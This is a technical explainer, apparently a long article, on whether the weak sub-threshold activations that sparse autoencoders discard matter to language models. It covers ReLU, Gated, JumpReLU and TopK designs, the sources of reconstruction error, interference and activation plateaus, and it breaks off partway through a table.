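# Whether the weak feature activity that sparse autoencoders discard matters to the model

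## What a sparse autoencoder throws away

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The activity is a vector, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, but many dictionary entries respond to something a person can recognise, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or text in Hebrew script. This makes SAEs useful in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations inside a network produce its outputs. For each piece of text, the SAE scores every entry, keeps the strong scores and sets the weak ones to zero. The vector it rebuilds from the remaining scores never quite matches the original, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. The weak scores may be noise that an SAE does well to remove, or they may hold information that the language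 model goes on to use. Most of the harm may also come from running the model on a rebuilt vector slightly unlike any it would have produced.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one activation vector per token, which has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small open model. SAEs are often attached to the residual stream, the running total from which each layer reads and to which it adds its output. In Google's Gemma 2 models, the vector after a layer equals the vector after the previous layer plus the outputs of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*). Because layers add to the total rather than replace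 it, a small component written by one layer can reach a much later layer intact. The component's size at the SAE's layer therefore may not show whether any later layer reads it.

Researchers commonly model an activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum of directions,

$$x \approx \sum_i w_i y_i .$$

Each direction $y_i$ stands for a feature, a property that the model represents and uses, and $w_i$ is the strength of that feature on the current token. Only a few strengths are above zero at once. If all the directions had to be perpendicular, a vector of 512 entries could hold at most 512 features. In superposition, the directions overlap slightly, which lets a model represent far more concepts than it has neurons, as Chanin and colleagues explain in *A is for Absorption*. Because of this overlap, any measurement along one feature's direction also includes a small false contribution from every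 other active feature that is not quite perpendicular to it. This contribution is called interference.

### The encoder and the decoder

The purpose of an SAE is to undo superposition. Its encoder takes $x$ and computes one number for each of $M$ latents, where $M$ is much larger than the number of entries in $x$:

$$\pi(x) = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(\pi(x)).$$

The number $\pi_i$ is the pre-activation of latent $i$, its raw score before any cut. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero. The decoder adds up what remains:

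$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = \sum_i z_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction that latent $i$ writes. Some versions subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ from $x$ before encoding, which makes no difference to the argument. Dictionaries range from 2,048 latents, which Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, trained on Pythia-70M, to the 16 million that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained on OpenAI's GPT-4.

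Much of the literature also calls latents "features". It is useful to keep the terms separate because a latent is part of the SAE and a feature is part of the language model, and whether a given latent matches any feature has to be tested.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder so as to lower a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

over a very large number of activation vectors, while the language model itself stays frozen. The vector $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error, $S$ is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets its price. Nothing in this loss depends on what the language model later does with $\hat{x}$. A component earns its place by reducing squared distance, and it can be small by that measure and still matter a good deal to the next layer.

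### Soft thresholds: ReLU with an L1 penalty

The baseline design uses the ReLU function for $\sigma$, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the L1 norm for $S$, which for non-negative latents is simply their sum. Researchers would like to penalise the number of active latents, but a count gives no useful gradient, so they penalise the sum instead. The decoder directions must also have length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by scaling the latents down and the directions up, without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents.

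The effect of the penalty is easiest to see when the directions are orthonormal, that is, of length one and mutually perpendicular. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse this case. Take a fixed $x$, leave the biases out, and look for the non-negative code $z$ with the lowest loss. Write $u_i = d_i \cdot x$ for the strength of $x$ along direction $i$. Since the directions do not overlap, the loss splits into one independent piece per latent:

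$$\|x - \textstyle\sum_i z_i d_i\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i = \text{const} + \sum_i \left[(z_i - u_i)^2 + \lambda z_i\right].$$

The derivative of each bracket is $2(z_i - u_i) + \lambda$, which equals zero at $z_i = u_i - \lambda/2$. Where that value is negative, the bracket only grows as $z_i$ rises from zero, so the minimum lies at zero. Hence

$$z_i = \max(u_i - \lambda/2,\; 0).$$

Statisticians call this a soft threshold. With $\lambda/2 = 1$, strengths of 10 and 0.8 become 9 and 0. Keeping the 0.8 at full strength would remove 0.64 of squared error but add 1.6 to the penalty, so zero gives a lower total. Lowering the 10 to 9 adds 1 to the squared error but reduces the penalty by 2.

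The formula therefore deletes every strength below $\lambda/2$ and understates every strength above it, an effect called shrinkage. Wright and Sharkey derive the same result from a single feature that is either on or off, and point out that the amount lost is constant. The weakest strengths that remain therefore lose the largest proportion of their size. When $\lambda/2$ is 1, a strength of 10 loses a tenth of its size and a strength of 1.2 loses five sixths.

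A component that is large in total can also disappear if it is thin everywhere. Ma and colleagues prove a bound for the case where a component of overall strength $b$ spreads at random over $k-1$ orthonormal directions. The expected squared length that the L1 code recovers from it is at most

$$b^2\,\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

With $\lambda/2 = 1$, a strength of 10 in a single direction keeps 81 percent of its squared length. If the same strength is spread over 900 directions, about a third of a unit in each, it keeps at most 0.3 percent. The theorem assumes a perfect dictionary, so the whole loss comes from the sparsity penalty. This is a stylised result about an ideal code, and Ma and colleagues offer it only as motivation for their experiments, but it shows that activity can be weak in every direction without being small in total.

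A trained SAE computes its code with one linear map and one ReLU instead of solving this minimisation for each input. When the decoder directions are orthonormal, an encoder whose rows equal those directions and whose biases all equal $-\lambda/2$ computes the optimal code, the soft threshold, exactly. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) likewise treats the ideal code and the ordinary ReLU SAE as identical when the dictionary is orthogonal. Real dictionaries have more directions than dimensions, so they cannot be orthogonal, and the encoder is only a fast approximation to the optimum, which is the solution of a classical regression method called the Lasso. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the approximation gets harder as the directions overlap more, because the optimal code then changes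 sharply with small changes in $x$.

### Hard thresholds: Gated, JumpReLU and TopK

Three later designs remove the penalty on strength and keep the cut. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, trace shrinkage to the fact that one number in the ReLU encoder settles both whether a latent is active and how strong it is. A Gated SAE computes two numbers instead:

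$$z = \mathbf{1}[\pi_{\text{gate}}(x) > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{mag}}(x)).$$

The first factor is a gate, one or zero for each latent, and the second factor sets the latent's strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of $\pi_{\text{gate}}$, so it can close some gates without lowering the strength of latents whose gates stay open. An extra loss term trains the gate scores to produce a good reconstruction by themselves, which provides a gradient for training the gate.

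In the version they recommend, the two paths share their directions and differ only in scale and bias. The encoder then reduces to a single linear map followed by the JumpReLU function, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, adopt directly:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} \pi_i & \text{if } \pi_i > \theta_i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every latent has its own learned threshold $\theta_i$, and a score above it passes unchanged. The penalty is now the count of active latents, so each one adds $\lambda$ to the loss whatever its strength. If the directions are orthonormal, zeroing a latent adds $u_i^2$ to the squared error, so the best code keeps it exactly when $u_i > \sqrt{\lambda}$. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives this hard threshold and the soft one from a common formula. It halves the squared error, so the hard threshold becomes $\sqrt{2\lambda}$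 and the soft one becomes $\lambda$.

A tiny change in the threshold $\theta_i$ usually doesn't change the loss on a single input, so that loss provides no gradient for training $\theta_i$. The average loss over many inputs does have a gradient, which *Jumping Ahead* estimates from the scores close to the threshold. When that gradient is zero, keeping a latent that scores exactly at its threshold improves reconstruction by $\lambda$ on average. The threshold is therefore a break-even point in squared distance, and doesn't indicate whether the language model uses anything below it.

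TopK uses no sparsity penalty. Gao and colleagues keep the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token, zero the rest and train on squared error alone. Because this loss doesn't reward small values, it doesn't shrink the activations that are kept, a point that *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) also makes. Whether a latent is kept now depends on the other latents' pre-activations. A latent with a pre-activation of 2 may be kept on a token where few others are active and zeroed on a token where $k$ others are higher, even if its feature is equally strong on both.

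With the same two scores, 10 and 0.8, the designs compare as follows.

| Design | Rule | 10 becomes | 0.8 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1, $\lambda/2 = 1$ | subtract 1, then zero what is negative | 9 | 0 |
| Gated, gate opens at a score of 1 | keep the strength if the gate is open | 10 | 0 |
| JumpReLU, $\theta = 1$ | keep the score if it exceeds 1 | 10 | 0 |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | keep the largest score | 10 | 0 |
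| TopK, $k = 2$ | keep the two largest scores | 10 | 0.8 |

Sub-threshold activity is the set of positive pre-activations that these rules set to zero. All of the designs also set negative pre-activations to zero. Zhu and colleagues object to that separately, arguing that some concepts have two poles, such as male and female, and that a non-negative latent can represent only one.

### Four sources of reconstruction error

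It is tempting to identify what the SAE throws away with the reconstruction error, since $x - \hat{x}$ is literally what goes missing. But several different failures feed into that vector. Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sum of linear features plus a remainder, $\text{Dense}(x)$, that no short sum of directions can express. Suppose the dictionary has latents for the first $m$ features, and latent $i$ has direction $d_i$ where the true direction is $y_i$, and value $z_i$ where the true strength is $w_i$. Leaving the biases aside, one can rearrange their decomposition into

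$$x - \hat{x} = \sum_{i \le m} (w_i - z_i)\,y_i \;+\; \sum_{i \le m} z_i\,(y_i - d_i) \;+\; \sum_{i > m} w_i y_i \;+\; \text{Dense}(x).$$

The first sum includes the weak latents that the autoencoder sets to zero. When a feature is active but its latent is zero, the error contains the feature's entire contribution $w_i y_i$. Only this source of error is directly related to sub-threshold activity, and the two do not match exactly. For example, the encoder may give an active feature a negative score, which leaves no positive score for the threshold to discard.

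The same sum includes shrinkage, wherever $z_i$ is above zero but below $w_i$. Wright and Sharkey looked for shrinkage by comparing lengths, and found that reconstructions from their L1 SAEs for Pythia-70M averaged less than 90 percent of the input's length at every layer but the last. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because an imperfect SAE must produce shorter vectors than its inputs even if it has no shrinkage, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues show in an appendix to the Gated SAE paper. Without shrinkage, the mean squared length of the reconstructions equals that of the inputs minus the mean squared error. If the squared error is a fifth of the squared input length, the reconstructions are therefore only about 89 percent as long as the inputs. The same caution applies to Engels and colleagues' finding that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of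 JumpReLU SAEs, are about 10 percent shorter than the originals.

Correcting the shrinkage gives better evidence of its effect than measuring length does. Wright and Sharkey attached a scaling factor to each latent, froze everything else and trained the factors without a sparsity penalty. The squared error fell by 6 percent. The damage to the model's predictions, which they measured by perplexity (a score that rises as the model predicts text less well), fell by 16 percent. So shrinkage did harm the model's predictions, but it accounted for only a small part of the error. The 6 percent is probably an underestimate, because shrinkage subtracts a constant, which multiplying can only approximately undo. Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran a stronger version of the test on a one-layer model, learning a shift as well as a scale, and closed only a small part of the gap between L1 and Gated SAEs. They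 conclude that the penalty had also led training to worse encoder and decoder directions, which rescaling afterward could not fix.

The third sum consists of features absent from the dictionary. The dense remainder can conveniently be counted with it, since the SAE has no latent for either. A bigger dictionary should shrink the third sum but not the dense remainder. Gao and colleagues find a similar pattern in their SAEs. Error falls steadily as the number of latents grows, but the trend fits better if it levels off above zero, and they suggest unstructured noise in the activations as one possible reason. A dictionary's nominal size can also overstate how many latents it uses, because some stop activating during training and never recover. In their experiments, up to 90 percent of latents stopped activating for good without countermeasures, compared with 7 percent in the 16-million-latent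 SAE that used them.

Introduced error is whatever the SAE adds to the vector. It arises when a latent fires more strongly than its feature warrants, when it fires though the feature is absent, or when its direction is slightly off (the second sum in the formula). Engels and colleagues use "Introduced" more broadly, for every discrepancy that involves a learned feature, including zeroed and shrunken latents. The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates lost content from added content.

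The reconstruction error therefore differs from the sub-threshold activity. Adding the full error back to $\hat{x}$ restores what the threshold removed, but it also restores the absent features and the dense remainder, undoes the shrinkage, and cancels the introduced error. If the language model then behaves better, restoring the weak latents may have contributed nothing to the improvement.

### A two-feature example

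Two features in two dimensions are enough to show how far the quantities can come apart. Let the feature directions be $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length one, and their overlap is $d_1 \cdot d_2 = 0.6$, a good deal more than one would expect between typical features but convenient for the arithmetic. The first feature is active at strength 3 and the second at strength 0.5:

$$x = 3\,d_1 + 0.5\,d_2 = (3.3,\ 0.4).$$

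Give the SAE the correct directions, an encoder equal to the transposed decoder and no biases. The pre-activations are then the dot products with $x$:

$$\pi_1 = 3.3, \qquad \pi_2 = 0.6 \times 3.3 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 2.30.$$

The second latent scores 2.30, although its feature has a true strength of 0.5. The other 1.8 is interference from the first feature ($3 \times 0.6$). The latent would score 1.8 even if its own feature were absent, which is why a threshold looks sensible. The first latent also scores 0.3 too high because of interference from the second feature.

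With a JumpReLU threshold of 2.5 on both latents, the first stays at 3.3 and the second drops to zero, so the reconstruction is $(3.3, 0)$. The error is $(0, 0.4)$, with a norm of 0.4.

The true contribution of the lost feature is $0.5\,d_2 = (0.3, 0.4)$, which has norm 0.5. The sub-threshold activity decodes to $2.30\,d_2 = (1.38, 1.84)$, which has norm 2.30, so adding it back would overshoot badly. The reconstruction error has norm 0.4, smaller than either. In the formula for the sources of error, it is the sum of $(0.3, 0.4)$ from the zeroed latent and an introduced error of $(-0.3, 0)$ from the first latent's excess. The error is small partly because these two terms partly cancel.

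The example makes SAEs look worse than they are in one respect, because it uses the transposed decoder as the encoder. In the recipe of Gao and colleagues, that is only the starting point, and training can move the encoder away from it. With two features in two dimensions, a linear encoder can recover 3 and 0.5 exactly. Its second row is $(0, 1.25)$, which gives $1.25 \times 0.4 = 0.5$. With more latents than dimensions, no linear map can cancel every overlap at once, so an SAE with thousands of extra latents has to apply its threshold to scores that contain some interference.

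### Measuring the loss

Two common measures look only at the SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower value means a sparser code. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An SAE that always returned the mean would score 1, and a perfect one would score 0. Neither number reveals what the error consists of. In the two-feature example the squared error is 0.16 against a squared length of 11.05, about 1.4 percent, which sounds excellent for a code that has lost one of the two features.

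Other measures put $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ while the language model runs, let the remaining layers compute as usual, and look at the predictions. Cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log p$ over tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the true next token. If that probability drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss on the token rises from 0.69 to 0.92. KL divergence compares the whole distribution before the swap, $p$, with the distribution after it, $q$:

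$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

KL divergence can detect changes that cross-entropy loss misses. Suppose the model gives the true token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong tokens 0.4 and 0.1, and substituting the autoencoder's reconstruction reverses the probabilities of the two wrong tokens. The cross-entropy loss on that token stays the same, while the KL divergence is 0.42. KL divergence is therefore the better measure of whether a model behaves differently, as opposed to worse.

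Papers often convert the rise in cross-entropy into a percentage called loss recovered, where 0 percent means replacing the activation with a vector of zeros and 100 percent means leaving it unchanged. This scale can make an SAE look better than it is, because zeroing the residual stream ruins the model's predictions. The Gated SAE paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues lists losses for layer 20 of Gemma-7B, where zeroing the residual stream raises cross-entropy from 2.54 to 19.59, while zeroing the MLP output raises it only to 2.69. A score of 98 percent would therefore mean an increase of about 0.34 at the first site and 0.003 at the second. Gao and colleagues report a score of 98.2 percent for their largest SAE on GPT-4. They also describe the same result in terms of compute, saying that GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicts text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's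 pretraining compute.

A gap of that size makes it important to know whether the language model would behave differently without the discarded part. We can't tell from the swap alone, because it removes the weak latents, the absent features and the dense remainder together, and also adds the SAE's own errors to the model.

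## The case that weak activations are noise

Zeroing a latent loses nothing if its feature was absent and interference alone produced the score. On the noise view, this is true of most of what an SAE discards, and most of the rest would not affect the language model anyway. The initial case for this view requires no unusual assumptions, because a simple calculation predicts a great many false scores.

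### False scores from interference

The two-feature example used an overlap of 0.6. Random directions in a large space overlap far less than that, but a real dictionary has thousands of them. Suppose that 60 features are active on a token, each at strength 10, with random directions in a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions (the width of Gemma 2 2B). Take a latent whose own feature is absent, and let its encoder row be the unit vector $d$ along that feature's direction. Its score is

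$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{60} 10\,(d_j \cdot d).$$

The dot product of two random unit vectors in $n$ dimensions has mean zero and variance $1/n$. The variance of $s$ is therefore $60 \times 10^2 / 2304 \approx 2.6$, and its standard deviation is about 1.6.

In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, more than 16,000 features are absent on this token, and half of them score above zero. That makes for many false positives, even if a single score of 1.6 looks negligible beside a 10. The table shows how many false positives pass a given cut, and how often the same cut zeroes a feature that is present at strength 3, whose score averages 3 with the same spread as the absent features' scores.

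| Cut | False positives | Features of strength 3 zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 8,200 | 3% |
| 3.2 (two standard deviations) | about 370 | 55% |
| 4.8 (three) | about 22 | 87% |
| 6.5 (four) | fewer than 1 | 98% |

A plain ReLU without a bias removes only negative values, so it would leave more than 8,000 latents active instead of 60. *Jumping Ahead*, by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, opens with a toy model of this problem, in which a latent's pre-activation is high when its feature is active and low, but not always negative, when the feature is absent. ReLU lets the low positive values through, and lowering the encoder bias enough to stop them would also shrink the values for active features. A separate threshold removes the low values without shrinking the high ones.

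The false scores also add no information, because each one is a fixed weighted sum of the strengths of the 60 active features. An SAE that recovers those 60 strengths therefore loses no information by setting the false scores to zero.

Training can reduce interference by adjusting the encoder rows and using the biases to absorb some of it. A small check suggests that it does so unevenly. In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) mention feeding random directions to an SAE with roughly 20,000 latents. Most often about 30 latents fired, but the count ranged from 10 to 20,000. Heimersheim, who ran the experiments, was unsure whether the encoder was the right tool for this.

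The last column of the table shows that a threshold of 3.2 zeroes more than half of the features present at strength 3, and that a threshold high enough to stop nearly every false positive zeroes almost all of these features. A threshold uses only the score, so it can't distinguish a real feature from interference when both score 3.

Suppose the token also has 60 features at strength 3. About 30 of them get positive scores below the 3.2 threshold, alongside some 7,700 false ones. Only about one in 250 of these positive scores then reflects a real feature, so by count they are mostly noise. But the weak features that score below the threshold make up about 4.5 percent of the vector's squared length, and the false scores make up none of it. The figure of 60 is an assumption, and the number of such features in a real activation has to be measured.

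The assumption that feature directions are random is also too simple. If the directions of related features overlap more than those of unrelated ones, a latent will get its largest false scores on text about subjects close to its own.

### How well weak examples fit a latent's meaning

Researchers usually identify what a latent responds to by reading text that activates it. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for a model that sorts news articles into four topics, using a TopK SAE with 6,144 latents, eight of which fire per token. One latent fires most strongly on mentions of nuclear weapons and atomic bombs. It fires more weakly on troops bound for Afghanistan and Iraq, a threat from Pakistan and a prime minister's return to politics. Kerrigan and colleagues describe these weaker activations as covering international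 conflict more broadly. Another latent fires most strongly on the Space Shuttle and weakly on other spacecraft, but also weakly on the verb "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space.

One would expect this if weak activations came from overlap with related features. Kerrigan and colleagues call the pattern common, but they illustrate it with these two latents and do not measure it. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, makes the same observation about L1-trained SAEs and credits it to Bricken and colleagues (2023).

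Gao and colleagues described each latent in GPT-2 small by a set of short word patterns with wildcards, built from up to 16 random activating examples. They then checked how many of another 16 activating examples the patterns matched. The share matched was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK SAEs as for ReLU SAEs of the same size and similar L0, at only slightly lower precision. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations, because TopK sets small activations to zero. But the two kinds of SAE also learned different dictionaries, so the missing weak activations may not explain the whole difference.

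Judging weak examples by a description based on strong ones biases the test against the weak ones. In *Llama Scope*, a language model writes each description from the 20 contexts that activate the latent most. Weak examples will fit such a description poorly even if the latent tracks one coherent concept. For example, a latent that tracks military danger might be described as tracking nuclear weapons, because they are the extreme case.

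*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) avoids the problem by using an intruder test, which needs no description of the latent. The test is run on SAEs for SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. An evaluating model sees four texts that activate a latent and one that does not, and has to pick the odd one out, so guessing would succeed a fifth of the time. All four activating texts come from the same tenth of the latent's activation distribution, so weak and strong activations can be scored separately. But even the lowest tenth contains only activations that the SAE kept, as do the weak examples in Kerrigan and colleagues' study. Applying these results to discarded activity requires assuming that the trend continues below the SAE's threshold.

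Activations that are hard for people to interpret can also still be useful to the model. One latent in the news classifier fires on sports statistics, and Kerrigan and colleagues found that the model gave the Sports category a high probability at every level of the latent's activation, including weak ones. This is only a correlation, as they acknowledge for their method in general, but it gives no sign that the weak activations mattered less. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that latents that stop firing when a prompt becomes more specific were slightly more likely to have the lowest interpretability scores. The paper warns against concluding that these latents are less relevant, since they may take part in more context-dependent computations.

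Gao and colleagues found that allowing more active latents per token in their SAEs made the latents harder to explain by word patterns. Up to a point, it also made them better at predicting known properties of text, such as sentiment, across 61 classification tasks. A researcher who tuned an SAE only for readable latents would therefore choose a sparser code than one who wanted it to recover known concepts.

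### Activation plateaus

Interference is a problem for the language model too, because any later layer that reads along a feature's direction picks up the same false score. Toy models suggest that networks computing in superposition need error correction to suppress small errors before they build up. If language models do this, they may well suppress small true scores along with the false ones.

Heimersheim and Mendel tested one consequence, that small perturbations to real activations should barely change the model's predictions. They took the activation entering the second layer of GPT-2 small, at the last token of a ten-token text, and rotated it in a random direction while keeping its length fixed. At each angle they ran the rest of the model and computed the KL divergence between the new and original predictions. Around a real activation, the divergence stays nearly flat until the rotation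 reaches about 40 degrees, a stretch called the activation plateau, and then climbs. Around a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the divergence rises immediately.

A 40-degree rotation is a large perturbation that moves the vector by 68 percent of its length. An error with a fifth of the vector's squared length corresponds to a rotation of about 26 degrees, so it would hardly affect the model's predictions if SAE errors acted like random perturbations.

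Thresholds could produce such a curve. In the interference example, a 40-degree rotation lowers each strength of 10 to 7.7. It also replaces some of the old interference with new noise, but the vector's length stays the same, so the scores of absent features keep their standard deviation of 1.6. A later layer with a threshold of 3.2 would still pick out nearly all of the 60 active features. Heimersheim offers a similar explanation, that a random perturbation spreads thinly over thousands of inactive features and causes little change in the model.

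*Evaluating Synthetic Activations Composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) describes a result by Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, that dampening an active latent changed the output almost as much as removing it. A feature at reduced strength may therefore do little of what it does at full strength, which is consistent with weak activations being noise.

Later experiments have found plateaus, or something like them, in models larger than GPT-2 small. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Stable Regions in the Residual Stream of LLMs*, moved in a straight line from one text's activation to another's in Qwen2 and OLMo models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" replacing "very", the output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and stayed nearly constant again. The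 jump was absent in untrained models and became sharper with training and model size. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced the effect in GPT-2 Large to the MLP blocks. Holding the MLP outputs fixed along the path removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed changed little.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) injected synthetic vectors into Llama, OLMo and Qwen models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Real activations generally grow in length from layer to layer, while synthetic ones with the same mean and covariance shrink at many layers. After more layers, the synthetic vectors begin to grow at close to the same rate as real activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model moving the vectors back towards regions where real activations lie.

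Plateaus may have nothing to do with interference. Lawrence, commenting on Heimersheim and Mendel's post, pointed out that a model that predicts well should give similar outputs for similar inputs, whether or not it uses superposition. Heimersheim agreed that the results don't test for superposition, but replied that some mechanism must still be damping the perturbations. The noise view depends less on what that mechanism is than on whether it also damps weak features, which point in particular directions rather than random ones.

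The evidence on direction is less comfortable for the noise view. Heimersheim and Mendel found that plateaus ended sooner when they perturbed one real activation towards another. Heimersheim later lost some confidence in that result, after Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, introduced a better baseline. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for Feature-Specific Error Correction in LLMs*, designed a more careful test. They perturbed activations towards a candidate feature direction such as gender, towards another such as wealth, and towards mixtures of the two, and recorded how far each perturbation had to go before the output changed by a set amount. They summarised the results with an exponent $p$. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to go further than either direction alone by a factor of

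$$2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}.$$

At $p = 2$ the factor is 1, and only the size of the perturbation matters. A larger $p$ means the model responds more to the pure directions than to their mixtures. The median $p$ was 2.3 for directions built from contrasting prompts, 2.2 for the decoder directions of frequently active SAE latents, and about 2.0 for random directions. The contrasting-prompt result held in six models, including Gemma 2 9B, although Janiak and colleagues had earlier named Gemma as an exception to their findings.

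With an exponent of 2.3, the mixture has to go only about 5 percent further. This may underestimate the effect, because in a toy model with known features the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were moderately misaligned. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also acknowledge that plateaus may reflect a general learned robustness instead of error correction. Under either explanation, the model is less tolerant along a single feature direction, so the finding supports the noise view for interference, which is spread over many directions, but weakens it for weak features, which each lie along one.

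Small changes can also add up. In the running example, deleting all 60 features of strength 3 turns the vector by about 17 degrees, well within the 40-degree plateau. But the deletion changes the score along each of those 60 directions by about 3, whereas a random perturbation of the same length would typically change each by 0.5. If a neuron's input weights point along the sum of the 60 directions, the weak features together add about 23 to its input, more than twice the most that one feature of strength 10 could add. Sixty independent false scores would mostly cancel in the same sum. This example doesn't show whether models have many neurons that pool weak features this way, but a test that perturbs in random directions would not find them.

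Some small differences clearly do affect the output. When Janiak and colleagues interpolated between texts that differed only in ending with "mist" or "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate throughout, with no plateau. They plotted the change relative to its total, so the absolute effect may have been small. Giglemiani and colleagues also found that synthetic activations built from SAE latents lack the plateaus that surround real ones. If only a few strong latents mattered, a well-chosen combination of them ought to have a plateau too. The weak remainder may help produce plateaus, or the latents may just have been combined in unnatural ways.

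### The error that scaling leaves behind

The remaining argument for the noise view concerns the reconstruction error as a whole. Gao and colleagues suggest unstructured noise as one reason their SAEs' error levels off above zero. Such noise has no recurring directions for a dictionary to learn, so an SAE that left it out would be working as intended.

But they suggest only that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, of which noise is the extreme case. Either would make the error level off, since a larger dictionary would do little to capture any dense remainder. Their fits show the floor falling by about 11 percent each time the number of active latents quadruples. Some of the floor may therefore be content that weaker latents could have expressed, although extra latents would also fit a little of any pure noise.

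"Noise" is a slightly misleading word, because a language model produces the same activation, apart from rounding errors, every time it processes the same text. The word can only refer to variation that has no compact description, and such variation may still be useful. For example, an encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key, but the recipient needs every character of it.

Even if the floor were noise, it would not follow that weak latents are noise, because an unstructured component belongs to the dense remainder rather than to the activity below the threshold.

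## The case that weak activations carry information

Interference can produce weak scores, but so can a strong signal that the model spreads over many directions. Each latent would pick up a part of the signal too small to pass the threshold, so the SAE would discard all of it. Ma and colleagues work out in an appendix how much a sparse code loses in this case.

### A signal spread over a thousand directions

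Their model of an activation has two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g.$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a cue, such as the word "wait", that appears whenever a language model reasons step by step, and $a$ is the cue's strength. The vector $g$ represents whatever differs between one piece of reasoning and another, such as the wording and the division into steps. Its coordinates along the other $k-1$ directions are random and normally distributed, each with variance $1/(k-1)$, so its expected squared length is one for any $k$. As in the earlier bound for the L1 code, all $k$ directions are orthonormal and included in the dictionary.

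If $a = b = 5$ and $k = 1{,}001$, the two parts each contribute 25 to an expected squared length of 50. The cue has its 25 in a single direction, while the spread part has 0.025 in each of its 1,000 directions, a typical strength of 0.16. These strengths are negative half the time, so a real SAE would need a second latent for each direction, pointing the opposite way, and we assume it has one.

An L1 penalty with $\lambda/2 = 1$ lowers the cue from 5 to 4 and removes almost all of the spread part. By the bound, less than a hundred-millionth of a unit out of 25 remains.

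The appendix covers only L1 and TopK, but the effect of JumpReLU is easy to calculate when the directions are orthonormal. A threshold of 1 is more than six standard deviations from zero, so at least one of the 1,000 strengths would exceed it on only about one token in four million. The reconstruction is therefore $5\,v_1$, which omits half of the squared length. Omitting the spread part gives a lower training loss than keeping it. A threshold of 1 corresponds to a penalty of 1 per active latent, so keeping the spread part would add 1,000 in penalties and reduce the squared error by only 25.

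TopK keeps the $K$ largest strengths, however small they are. The probability that it drops the cue is at most $2(k-1)\,e^{-a^2(k-1)/2b^2}$, here $2{,}000\,e^{-500}$, which is effectively zero. For the spread part, Ma and colleagues prove that the expected share of squared length it keeps is at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\,\bigl(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\bigr).$$

With $K = 32$, the bound is 55 percent. The true figure is lower, nearer 20 percent, because the bound treats every kept strength as equal to the largest. Keeping half of the spread part would take about 124 latents. Even 20 percent is too high for a real activation, which contains other features that would take up some of the 32 places.

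The loss depends heavily on how many directions the signal occupies. With the spread part's total strength fixed at 5, the table shows the share of its squared length that each rule keeps.

| Directions | Typical strength in each | L1, $\lambda/2 = 1$ | JumpReLU, $\theta = 1$ | TopK, $K = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.12 | 19% | 85% | 100% |
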